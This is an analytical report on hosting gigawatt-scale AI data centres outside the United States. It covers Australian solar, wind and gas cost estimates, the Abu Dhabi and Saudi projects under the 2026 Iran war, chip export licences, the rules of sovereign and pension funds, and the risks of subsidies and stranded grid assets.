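Australia's biggest projects are still mostly plans. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, for an A$7 billion campus in western Sydney, but a memorandum of this kind doesn't oblige OpenAI to rent anything. Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company working with Nvidia, announced a programme that would reach 1.6 GW by 2028, starting in Melbourne and Tasmania. That power would be spread over several sites, so the total doesn't show whether any one of them could train a frontier model. To reach 1.6 GW by 2028, Australia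 would have to build faster than almost anyone outside the United States has, starting from almost nothing.

### Running 1 GW on sun and wind

Suppose a developer in Australia wants to supply a constant 1 GW mostly from new solar and wind farms. The *capacity factor* of a plant is its average output as a share of its maximum. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has used 19 to 32% for large solar farms and 29 to 48% for onshore wind in its yearly *GenCost* reports. Take 25% for solar and 35% for wind, and let each supply half the energy:

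- solar: 0.5 GW / 0.25 = 2 GW;
- wind: 0.5 GW / 0.35 = 1.4 GW.

That is enough only on average. Batteries lose some energy, and on sunny, windy days the farms produce more than the cluster can use or store. Building 30% extra gives 2.6 GW of solar and 1.9 GW of wind, a total of 4.5 GW for a 1 GW load.

At night, the battery has to supply whatever the wind farms can't. On a calm night, the wind farms might run at 10% of capacity and supply 0.19 GW, which leaves 0.81 GW for the battery. Over 14 hours that comes to a little over 11 GWh, so the developer buys 12 GWh of storage. This still isn't enough for several calm days in a row. With average sun and the same weak wind, the solar and wind farms together produce about 20 GWh a day and the cluster uses 24, so the battery can't fully recharge.

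A cloudy, calm winter week is worse. If solar output falls to half its average and wind stays at 10%, the farms supply 0.5 GW and the cluster falls almost 60 GWh short over five days. Covering that shortfall would take a battery five times as large. It is much cheaper to add gas turbines or engines that can run the whole site and use them only in bad weather.

The costs below assume round prices of $1 million per megawatt for solar, $2.2 million per megawatt for wind and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries. The gas figure is inferred from the Carnegie model, in which doubling turbine prices reduces the value of a 100 MW site by $168 million.

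| Part | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 2.6 GW | $2.6 billion |
| Wind farms | 1.9 GW | $4.2 billion |
| Batteries | 12 GWh | $2.4 billion |
| Gas backup | 1 GW | $1.7 billion |
| Total | | $10.9 billion |

This would add over a quarter to the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives for a gigawatt of computing. The alternative is to buy only the turbines and burn gas all year. A simple turbine needs about 10 gigajoules of gas per megawatt-hour, so at $8 a gigajoule, close to recent prices in eastern Australia, the fuel would cost $700 million a year. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries that replaced 85% of the gas would save about $600 million a year. Over 25 years, at a 6% discount rate, those savings are worth $7.7 billion today, less than the $9.2 billion the equipment costs. Gas would have to cost nearly $10 a gigajoule for the savings to match that cost, before counting maintenance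 and new batteries.

So the long-run costs are fairly close, and a developer could easily prefer the renewable version to satisfy the government or its own customers. But that comparison depends on the gas backup. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that solar with batteries in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would come to about $2.4 billion a year for this cluster. A developer with no backup, or one paying American equipment prices, could pay several times as much as in this example.

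Delay matters much more than any of these differences. At the Carnegie discount rate, a gigawatt site that opened two years late would lose about $11 billion of its value, more than the combined cost of the solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Wind farms in Australia can spend years in planning before construction, so the developer should start on gas or whatever the grid can supply, and add wind and solar power as it becomes ready.

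Using gas as a bridge would also involve a delay, because Australian buyers wait for the same large turbines as everyone else. Solar farms with batteries may be faster, since Newkirk and colleagues assume they take two years to build. Supplying the whole gigawatt without wind would take about 5.2 GW of panels and 14 GWh of batteries. At the prices above, that would cost around $8 billion, slightly less than a mix of solar and wind, but the site would burn more gas in winter. Small engines could fill some of the gap.

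Australia could probably power a gigawatt cluster by the early 2030s, and it has room for many more after that. Before 2030, it is better suited to sites of a few hundred megawatts. France can supply a gigawatt sooner because its reactors are already built and developers need only a grid connection.

### Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India

Japan has no real electricity surplus. It imports almost all of its fuel, so each reactor it restarts mostly replaces imported gas and coal. Its eastern and western grids also run at different frequencies and can exchange only limited power. Japan is therefore a reasonable place for its own companies' computing but a poor one for computing the United States cannot house.

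South Korea has spare power on its east coast, where large plants can't send all their electricity to the Seoul region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the main new line between the two regions is eight years late. A data centre on the coast could use some of the spare power, but one near Seoul would join a grid where more than half of the upgrade projects are behind schedule.

The United Kingdom imports electricity overall, but Scotland often has more wind power than its lines can carry south. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland, compared with five or more in some other parts of the country. Britain has a single wholesale price, so a data center in Scotland wouldn't pay less for using the surplus, and it would still need another source of power in calm weather.

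India builds power plants on a larger scale than any other ally or partner in this group, and companies have announced data-centre projects there of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW, according to Europe 2031. But its own demand is growing fast, and a transmission line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months, with land disputes often adding years. India therefore has little surplus to use today, but developers could build new supply there.

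## What the Gulf states offer, and what the 2026 war changed

The French state prepares sites because a developer would otherwise need agreement from a landowner, a municipality, a grid operator and several permitting authorities. In Abu Dhabi, the emirate that hosts the UAE's main AI project, one government controls nearly all of these. It controls the land and issues the permits, and state companies buy and deliver the electricity, supply the gas and run the nuclear plant.

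The UAE's leadership also controls much of the money. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, whose subsidiary Khazna builds the data centres. According to CSIS, he also heads the investment fund MGX and oversees sovereign wealth reportedly worth $1.5 trillion.

As the single owner, the state in Abu Dhabi can start on the substation before a tenant has signed a lease, because it is also funding the data centre and will bear the loss if no tenant comes. In Norway, investors and the grid operator wait for proof from each other. Opponents are also less of an obstacle in Abu Dhabi. The campus at Fouju faces six legal challenges, but residents of Abu Dhabi have no comparable way to stop a project that the ruling family wants.

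A single owner still has to wait for turbines and transformers from the same backlogged factories that supply Texas, and needs an American export licence for the most advanced chips.

### Electricity and the summer peak

Gas generates most of the UAE's electricity, and four reactors at Barakah supply about a quarter. The planned 5 GW campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). At full load, it would use slightly more than Barakah produces. The UAE therefore has no surplus on this scale and will have to build most of the supply.

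Electricity demand in the Gulf peaks in summer and drops steeply in winter. A large cluster could run on otherwise idle gas plants for much of the year, but in summer it would need almost as much new capacity as it draws.

Solar power suits this pattern fairly well, though demand stays high on hot evenings after sunset. In January 2025 the state-owned developer Masdar and Abu Dhabi's power buyer announced a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries. It is expected to cost about $6 billion and is meant to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027. The all-solar Australian cluster in the earlier example needed about the same number of panels and 14 GWh of batteries. The Emirati plant could supply about a fifth of the campus's power without the wait for a gas turbine.

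GovAI found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, so cheap electricity isn't the UAE's main attraction. It could be a bigger attraction in Saudi Arabia, where the standard industrial tariff has long been 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. A data centre paying this rate would spend 36% less on electricity than the American site in the Carnegie model. That would add about $160 million to the value of a 100 MW site, roughly the amount it would lose from a three-month delay.

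### The Abu Dhabi campus

The Emirati and American presidents attended the groundbreaking in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes the first part, Stargate UAE, as a $30 billion cluster with 1 GW of computing.

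Khazna has finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers are now testing the site's power and cooling systems before it goes into service. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). This is significant progress for the UAE, which had never built a data centre of 100 MW or more when GovAI compared costs.

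Promoters of Gulf sites often promise first power within 18 months of groundbreaking. For the Abu Dhabi campus, that deadline was November 2026, and the buildings were finished a few weeks later. The project nearly met the deadline if "first power" means electricity for testing, but missed it if the term means chips doing useful work. In June, the first phase was still expected to be operational by the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That is still possible, but only a few weeks remain for commissioning. Carnegie's estimate of 22 months for the UAE would end in March 2027.

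Even 18 months would not be unusually fast for the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first 147 MW running after 13 months. The Emirati campus is fast compared with most projects in Europe or Canada, but a developer with a good site in Texas could probably match it.

The UAE's advantage is greater for large sites. Epoch AI expected 1.4 GW in Abu Dhabi by January 2028, which may be the 1 GW cluster with cooling and other overheads included. Neither Fouju nor Alberta is likely to have a gigawatt before about 2030, so Stargate UAE would probably reach that size before any of the allied sites even if it were a year late.

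### Chip licences

Abu Dhabi can fill these buildings only if the US government approves the chip exports. In late 2024 the Biden administration reportedly licensed Nvidia H100s for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE, according to CSIS. In May 2025 the two governments were reportedly discussing exports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. At 2 kW per chip, the full 500,000 would add 1 GW of computing each year.

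The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would use about 70 MW. Filling the 200 MW first phase would take roughly 100,000 chips, so G42 would need either more licences or tenants with their own. American companies can apply for licences separately, and Microsoft has received several.

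The Gulf's speed therefore depends partly on American politics. A developer in Norway or Canada also uses American chips, but is much less likely to finish a building and then have to wait for permission to install them.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, aims for 3 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It also plans more than 6 GW, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. The larger figure probably covers a longer period, since Humain originally spoke of 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034.

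Its recent projects are much smaller. The table combines figures from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (all 2026).

| Project | Size | Position in autumn 2026 |
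|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW, as part of a planned 1.5 GW | Under construction, first capacity due in 2028 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain was seeking a contractor |
| Expanded Nvidia deal | 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer | Announced |
| Capacity with Amazon | Up to 50 MW | Due by 2028 |

Even if none of these overlap, they total about 334 MW, a ninth of Humain's 3 GW target for 2030. Humain has other plans, including a 500 MW data centre for xAI that the companies announced in November 2025, but it would have to build far faster to reach its target.

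Oxagon shows that a single owner doesn't guarantee speed. It is the industrial city of Neom, the Saudi state's development on the Red Sea, and has land already zoned for industry. The state's Public Investment Fund owns Neom and holds a majority of Humain. In February 2025 Neom and the developer DataVolt planned to have 1.5 GW operating by 2028, but MEED now reports 100 MW for that year. The state could remove the permitting delays, but it still needed customers, chips and money.

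The contract for Al-Saad is worth an estimated $1 billion, or $10 per watt for the first 100 MW. This is a little below the $11.30 per watt that Turner & Townsend gave for Saudi Arabia in 2025, so the war doesn't seem to have made this project unusually expensive so far. The final price will depend on the bids.

### The case for hosting in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue first that the Gulf states can build quickly and have ample energy, and the Abu Dhabi campus is good evidence for this. If American sites ran short in 2028, the campus could be the only large alternative ready to host a gigawatt of computing.

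Gulf money is also attractive because some of it goes to the United States. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to American chips, according to The Straits Times. The Gulf deals could therefore increase computing in both the Gulf and the United States. Supporters can fairly say that no allied government has offered anything similar.

Another argument for the Gulf is its location between Europe, Africa and Asia. The campus's backers say nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE. A signal could travel that distance through fibre and back in about 32 milliseconds. Short delays help companies that want to serve India or East Africa, especially with voice assistants, but do little for the computing that the United States cannot house, most of which can tolerate longer delays.

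The strategic argument, as CSIS describes it, is that the United States can draw undecided countries away from Chinese technology by offering them chips, models and cloud services that China can't match at scale. Export licences let Washington attach conditions to the offer. G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and removed $1.7 to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment. Microsoft told CSIS that its staff had watched the removal of some of the Huawei equipment.

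This is real leverage, but it doesn't mean the United States has to put its largest clusters in Abu Dhabi. If China can't supply a comparable package, the UAE has a strong reason to accept American conditions in exchange for much less than 5 GW. Supporters of putting the clusters there could reply that China will eventually catch up and that a country with gigawatts of American equipment will find it hard to switch. That is a good reason to sell the UAE enough computing for its own economy, but a weaker reason to train frontier models there, particularly since the extent of the Emirati break with China is still disputed.

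### The strikes and the threat to Stargate UAE

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

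In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Data centres are hard to defend. At Epoch AI's prices, 200 MW of computing costs about $7.6 billion in chips, buildings and equipment, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker can stop the chips without hitting them by destroying the transformers or cooling equipment they depend on, much of which is outdoors and slow to replace. The gas supply is also exposed, and a drone attack in March stopped operations at the UAE's Shah gas field.

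Emirati officials responded by reviewing the whole campus. They had planned a single 26-square-kilometre site, but four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The new design would include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase should continue in its present location with some added protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

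Spreading out the campus wouldn't prevent large training runs. A signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel between sites 300 km apart, much less than in Epoch AI's 4,800 km example, so the UAE could link them if it laid enough fibre. But each site would need its own substation, cooling and air defence. The mountains are in Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah, which have their own rulers and control their own land. Abu Dhabi would therefore lose some of the simplicity that let it move quickly.

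### What the war does to a site's value

Before the war, a 100 MW site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than an American one in the Carnegie model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then modelled a short war and a prolonged one. The losses below are a rough breakdown based on capital costs of $3.8 billion, including $920 million for construction. They exclude taxes and the effect of insurance on terminal value.

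| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months (about $300 million) | 1 year (about $590 million) |
| Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | 10% (about $90 million) | 20% (about $180 million) |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital costs | 0.5% (about $160 million over 12 years) | 1% (about $320 million over 12 years) |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

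In a prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries, and Finland, Canada and India would all be more attractive than the UAE. Delay is the largest cost in both scenarios, but insurance is the hardest to estimate. Ordinary commercial policies often exclude armed conflict, so an owner has to buy separate cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of this cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the war began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, while insurers reduced the amount they would cover.

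That is a rate of 5%, five times the assumption for a prolonged war. Insuring the whole 100 MW site at that rate would cost $190 million a year, nearly three times the American site's electricity bill. Over 12 years, the premiums would have a present value of about $1.6 billion, more than the total losses in the prolonged scenario. An owner would probably not pay this for 12 years. Premiums should fall if the attacks stop, and a hyperscaler could insure only part of the site or bear the risk itself. The Emirati government could also promise to cover war damage. Someone would still bear the risk, however, and the Carnegie figures may be too favourable to the UAE if premiums stay high.

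The war has also affected shipping and staffing for construction projects. It disrupted the port of Jebel Ali and also Fujairah, which would otherwise be the natural alternative because it lies outside the Strait of Hormuz. Developers can fly in chips, but heavy equipment such as transformers normally comes by sea. Some developers in the region have relaxed their rules on working in person, and one workforce analyst thinks salaries may have to include hazard pay. Specialist engineers can easily find work in Texas instead.

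The model also barely accounts for the risk of concentrating computing at one site. A developer with a hundred small sites can keep working if it loses one, but a company that trains its main AI model in Abu Dhabi could lose months of progress if a strike cut the site's power. Copies of the saved model elsewhere would protect the work already done, but the developer would still need another gigawatt to finish the run. Overflow capacity is meant to guard against delays in America, so a site that might be out of action for months is worth less for that purpose than its average uptime suggests.

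### The war and the buildout since

The conflict now looks much more like the prolonged scenario. At the start of November, days of Iranian talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough (AsiaOne, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish*, 2026). President Trump has since ruled out further agreements with Iran (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, *Middle East conflict*, 2026). At the Doha Forum in early December, leaders worried that the war had no clear way out (ABC News, *Iran says war with US remains volatile*, 2026). The war had damaged economic infrastructure across the region and still had no end in sight (PBS News, *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile*, 2026).

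Saudi Arabia is in a related conflict with Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis, and the two sides exchange attacks almost daily. Houthi strikes have hit oil facilities, airports and towers in Riyadh's financial district, and in early December a projectile struck an office tower in central Riyadh, according to *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026). The same week, an unidentified projectile hit a tanker near the Strait of Hormuz. Humain wants to build its Al-Saad data centre in Riyadh, so a developer that moved there from the UAE would still be within range of attack.

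Investment has continued despite the war. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war. Amazon, which had three data centres damaged, said at the end of August that it would still open its first Saudi cloud region in December. The unnamed American customer for 50 MW of Humain's computing also signed up during the war.

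This activity is weaker evidence of confidence in the Gulf than it looks. Khazna had started the first Emirati buildings long before the war, and companies rarely abandon half-finished projects. Amazon had also committed to its Saudi region earlier. Much of Humain's new money comes from the Saudi state, including the national oil company, Aramco, which has bought 49% of Humain. The 50 MW contract is better evidence because an American company chose it despite the war, but losing 50 MW would do little harm to a hyperscaler.

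So far, the war seems to have delayed the first 200 MW by much less than either Carnegie scenario assumes. If chips are running there by March 2027, the project will have matched the pre-war estimate. The next 800 MW will be a better test of the war's effect, since the companies have to ship most of the equipment and hire most of the workers in wartime. Khazna is only now bringing in crews for the next phase, and Reuters could not determine how much the redesign would add to the campus's cost or schedule.

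## Who would pay for the clusters

The war has made Gulf sites riskier, but the Gulf states still have a lot of money to invest. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 1 GW cluster needs about $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for everything else, including buildings, power equipment and cooling. For a 5 GW campus, those amounts rise to $130 billion and $60 billion. Only the non-server costs vary much between countries. A host where they were 20% lower would save a developer $2.4 billion on 1 GW, or about 6% of the total.

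Computing equipment, the larger part of the cost, is also a recurring expense. In the Carnegie model, the owner replaces the chips every four years, so a 1 GW site needs three sets in 12 years. At today's prices, that brings the total to $90 billion, including $78 billion for computing equipment.

The largest companies can afford these sums. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. One gigawatt would cost about 6% of that spending and 5 GW about 28%, and a company would spread the cost over several years.

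### Where the money comes from

A hyperscaler can pay for a cluster out of its own profits. This is usually the fastest method because the company doesn't have to convince a lender. The company keeps all of the profit from the cluster and bears all of the risk. It mainly wants the host to deliver power on time and not change the rules.

Companies with smaller profits have to borrow. They typically sign up a tenant for ten years or more and use the promised rent to repay the loan, so the lender cares most about whether the tenant can pay. Bitdeer's 16-year contract at Tydal could support such a loan. The owners must also put in some of their own money, called *equity*, which takes the first losses. Aligned, an American data-centre company, raised $12 billion in January 2025, $5 billion of it equity and the rest debt, according to CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers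 in $40B Deal*. In the same proportions, a 1 GW cluster would need about $16 billion of equity and $22 billion of debt.

Delay is riskier for a borrower than for a hyperscaler. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that borrowers must often arrange financing in advance, so interest builds up while they wait and the deal may collapse. If a developer had already drawn the full $22 billion at 8% interest, a year's delay would add almost $1.8 billion in interest. Lenders also have reason to be wary of chips as collateral, because chips lose value much faster than buildings do.

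Sovereign wealth funds mostly supply equity. They can wait a long time for a return, and some also want benefits for their country, such as chips or a local industry. Pension funds have to pay pensions for decades, so a finished building with a reliable tenant suits them well. They have less reason to own chips that need replacing in four years. It would therefore make sense for a hyperscaler to buy the chips for an allied site and for pension funds to own the building and the power equipment. The funds would then need to provide $12 billion per gigawatt instead of $38 billion.

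### What the big funds are allowed to buy

The Carnegie paper's main example of allied capital is Norway's oil fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The Norwegian fund now holds about $2.3 trillion, according to *“AI尽头是电力”催热绿电资产估值 全球最大主权基金寻求加仓但直言“太贵”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That would buy 60 GW of computing, but the fund's rules prohibit almost all of that investment.

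Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only outside Norway, and about 70% of its money is in shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. It owns parts of many large technology companies. But when it buys existing shares in Microsoft, the money goes to the previous shareholder and does not finance construction. It can finance construction more directly by buying new bonds from companies that are building data centres.

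Norway's wealth fund has little room to own data centres. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment Mandate Government Pension Fund Global* limits unlisted infrastructure to renewable energy. A data centre could count as unlisted property, but property other than offices, shops, logistics and housing can make up at most 10% of the fund's unlisted property portfolio. In December 2025 the fund had 3.3% of its assets in property, about half of it unlisted, according to The Star's *Norway’s US$2 trillion wealth fund shuns data centres* (2025). The unlisted property portfolio is therefore worth roughly $35 billion, which limits property outside those four categories to about $3.5 billion, less than a third of what the buildings and power equipment for 1 GW of data centres cost.

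Alexander Knapp, who runs the fund's property division, told Bloomberg that data centres wouldn't form a major part of its new strategy. The fund already owns shares in Digital Realty, a listed data-centre company, and Knapp was content to stay out of private deals while the market was moving so fast. CoStar News (2025) reported that the fund would now target data centres, but Knapp's account is more convincing because he makes the decisions and his account fits the fund's mandate.

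The fund could do more for the electricity supply. It may put up to 2% of its assets, about $46 billion, into unlisted renewable energy, but has invested only about 0.5%, or 1% including commitments to 2030, according to 金融界. It has slowed its purchases this year because prices are too high. It could help pay for wind farms that supply a cluster in France or Canada, but not in Australia, because it can make these direct investments only in Europe and North America.

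Changing these rules would be slow. Norway's parliament endorses decisions that greatly affect the fund's risk (*The Government Pension Fund 2025*, white paper, 2025). In 2018 the government refused to let the fund buy unlisted shares, citing fees and a lack of transparency (Infrastructure Investor, *Norway’s SWF dealt PE blow*, 2018). The fund's chief still wants access to private equity. Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, goes further, proposing that oil-fund money be used for AI inside Norway, which would overturn the rule that the fund invests abroad.

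Canadian and Australian pension funds are individually smaller but much freer to choose their investments. CPP Investments, which manages money for Canada's national pension plan, must seek the highest return without undue risk of loss and can buy almost any kind of asset in any country. Australia's superannuation funds, which invest workers' compulsory retirement savings, must act in their members' best financial interests.

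| Investor | Size | What it can buy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | $2.3 trillion | Mostly listed shares and bonds, outside Norway | Shares in Digital Realty |
| CPP Investments, Canada | C$714 billion (March 2025) | Almost anything, at home or abroad | C$225 million loan for a 54 MW site in Ontario (2025) |
| Australian superannuation funds | About A$4.3 trillion in total (mid-2025) | Almost anything that serves members' finances | AustralianSuper's $1.5 billion investment in DataBank, an American company (2024) |
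| PIF, Saudi Arabia | Over $1 trillion | Assets at home and abroad, with a duty to develop the Saudi economy | Majority of Humain |
| MGX's first fund, Abu Dhabi | $49 billion | AI companies, chips and data centres | Part of the $40 billion purchase of Aligned (2026) |

The allied funds have far more money than MGX, but no allied government can simply order them to invest in a cluster. A Canadian fund that finds a better return in Virginia than in Alberta has good reason to choose Virginia. The Saudi government can direct PIF more easily, but PIF has many other Saudi projects to fund.

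MGX can move quickly because it exists to invest in AI. Abu Dhabi founded it in 2024, and its first fund has already invested in 14 companies, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that the money came from regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions, so some foreign pension savings are reaching AI companies through Abu Dhabi.

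Abu Dhabi's financial centre reports more than $100 billion of AI capital, but this total also needs some care. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, notes that the announcement describes the money as both deployed and held, and that one fund accounts for half of it.

### Gulf money without Gulf sites

The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs the Gulf's energy and capital to build new computing capacity. The argument about capital contains two claims: that American developers need Gulf money, and that they must build in the Gulf to get it.

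Hyperscalers already spend so much that they hardly need Gulf money. AI developers with smaller profits have more use for it. MGX has invested in OpenAI and joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, and raising equity lets these companies rent more computing. Other investors might have replaced MGX in these rounds, perhaps on worse terms, so its money is helpful but probably not essential.

The evidence against the second claim is much stronger. In July 2026, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) completed their purchase of Aligned (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). Microsoft, MGX and two American investment firms began AIP in 2024. Aligned has 51 campuses with more than 6.4 GW of operating and planned capacity, concentrated in established markets such as Northern Virginia, according to Capacity's *AIP, MGX and BlackRock’s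 GIP complete $40bn acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). That is more capacity than the whole Abu Dhabi campus.

Most of that purchase didn't pay for new computing. The sellers, funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie, had owned Aligned since 2018 and expanded it from just 85 MW (Macquarie Asset Management, 2026). The buyers promised another $5 billion for growth (Bacudo, 2026, *AIP, MGX & GIP buy Aligned Data Centres for USD $40bn*). At $12 billion per gigawatt excluding computing equipment, that would build about 400 MW. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that advised one of AIP's backers, AIP hopes to turn $30 billion of equity into as much as $100 billion by borrowing. If Aligned borrowed in the same proportion, the $5 billion could build about 1.4 GW, though tenants would still have to supply the chips.

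MGX is also helping to pay for the campus at Fouju, and its partners now talk of 3 GW across France after adding a second site. Warner (2026), in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific*, reports that in September MGX was looking for data-centre assets in that region. An allied host can therefore accept Gulf capital while keeping the machines out of range of Iranian drones.

The money may still come with conditions. The UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites in return for access to American chips, so some of its foreign investment could depend on what Washington allows in the UAE. But MGX now has outside investors who expect a return, which makes it harder for the fund to withhold money from a profitable project for political reasons.

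An investor's influence depends on what it owns. A small stake in an AI developer usually brings financial information and access to executives, but no say over daily decisions. The owners of a data-centre company can choose where it builds, which tenants it accepts and when it expands, so MGX has more direct influence through Aligned, which it co-owns. In France, MGX could slow the later phases by declining to fund them. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so even a purely commercial investment gives a senior foreign official a relationship with companies and governments that matter to AI. A host country that dislikes this could limit MGX's voting rights or seek more money from pension funds.

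### Should hosts subsidise them?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that government spending on cheaper electricity for data centres is "likely to be money wasted", because a site that gets online earns enough to pay for its own power. They recommend that governments speed up permits and grid connections instead. They are also sceptical of India's 20-year tax holiday, which could save the owner of a 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars.

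Subsidies may still affect where a site is built, because a site that would be profitable anywhere can go to another country. The Indian tax holiday is worth about as much as a year's delay would cost a developer, so it could well change the developer's choice. If the developer would otherwise have gone to Texas, India gives up tax it would never have collected. But this doesn't show that the site is worth having. At Tydal's ratio of jobs to power, a 100 MW site would employ about 56 people, and the tax relief would come to about $9 million per job. Even if an Indian site employed five times as many, the relief would be nearly $2 million per job.

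Britain has a better argument for discounted power. Its AI Growth Zones offer up to £24 off each megawatt-hour in Scotland, which partly makes up for the lack of a separate Scottish price zone. Using the Carnegie model's electricity figures, the discount would add about $190 million to the value of a 100 MW site, slightly more than opening three months sooner would. When the site uses wind power that would otherwise be wasted, other customers may save money too. Calm weather leaves no surplus wind power to use, so a discount limited to windy hours would be fairer.

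Public programmes can also be slow. The European Union plans up to five "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later construction hadn't begun on any Gigafactory. A private developer would have lost much of the subsidy's value by waiting.

Hosts with scarce power are offering data centres less favourable terms. Finland and Sweden have ended tax breaks, Ontario wants to charge data centres more, and Norway plans to make them apply for licences as part of a policy of "controlled growth" (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). Foreign companies own more than 90% of Norway's data-centre capacity, and the economist Øivind Nilsen asks which data centres benefit the country (NHH, *Foreign companies dominate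 data centre capacity*, 2026). A government in that position has little reason to offer a subsidy and would do better to spend public money on substations and prepared land, which shorten the wait and could be used by a factory if the data centre never came.

### What happens if demand for AI falls

In the Carnegie model, a site would probably lose about a third of its value if weaker demand cut its revenue by 20%. Owners and lenders take that loss first. The host's main risk is a *stranded asset*, such as a power line or plant that no longer has enough customers to pay for it.

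Suppose a grid company spends $2 billion on lines for a 1 GW cluster and recovers the cost over 40 years at 6% interest. The tenant pays about $133 million a year. If it leaves after eight years, almost $1.9 billion is still outstanding, because most of each early payment goes to interest. Other customers would have to cover it unless a new tenant arrived.

The grid company could instead recover the cost over 16 years, the length of the Tydal contract. The tenant would then pay about $198 million a year, less than 1% of what a full 1 GW site initially earns in the Carnegie model. About $1.2 billion would still be outstanding after eight years, so the host should also require a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company. A hyperscaler could easily provide one, but a young AI company may struggle to and is also more likely to leave.

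The danger differs between hosts. In Norway and Ontario, other companies are already waiting for power and could take over a good connection. At a remote Alberta site with its own gas plant, the developer and its lenders would bear most of the loss. Abu Dhabi would lose on several investments at once, since the state has money in the buildings, the power supply and the AI companies that rent computing.

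Norway has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because its oil fund already owns so much AI stock. According to *Who Rules Norway's Oil Fund?* (Teige, 2026), a one-day jump in Nvidia's share price in November would have added about €12.3 billion to the fund if it still held the shares it reported in June. That is more than the value of all the fund's unlisted renewable energy investments. An equally large fall could come just as data centres in Narvik were losing their tenants.

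## Who controls a cluster on allied soil, and how safe it is

A fund that pays for a cluster may get a vote on where the next one goes, but others decide what the machines do and whether they keep running. The US government controls exports of AI chips, and Nvidia chooses which customers get them first. The owner, usually American, operates the machines. The host country controls the land, electricity, taxes and courts.

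| Who | What they can stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
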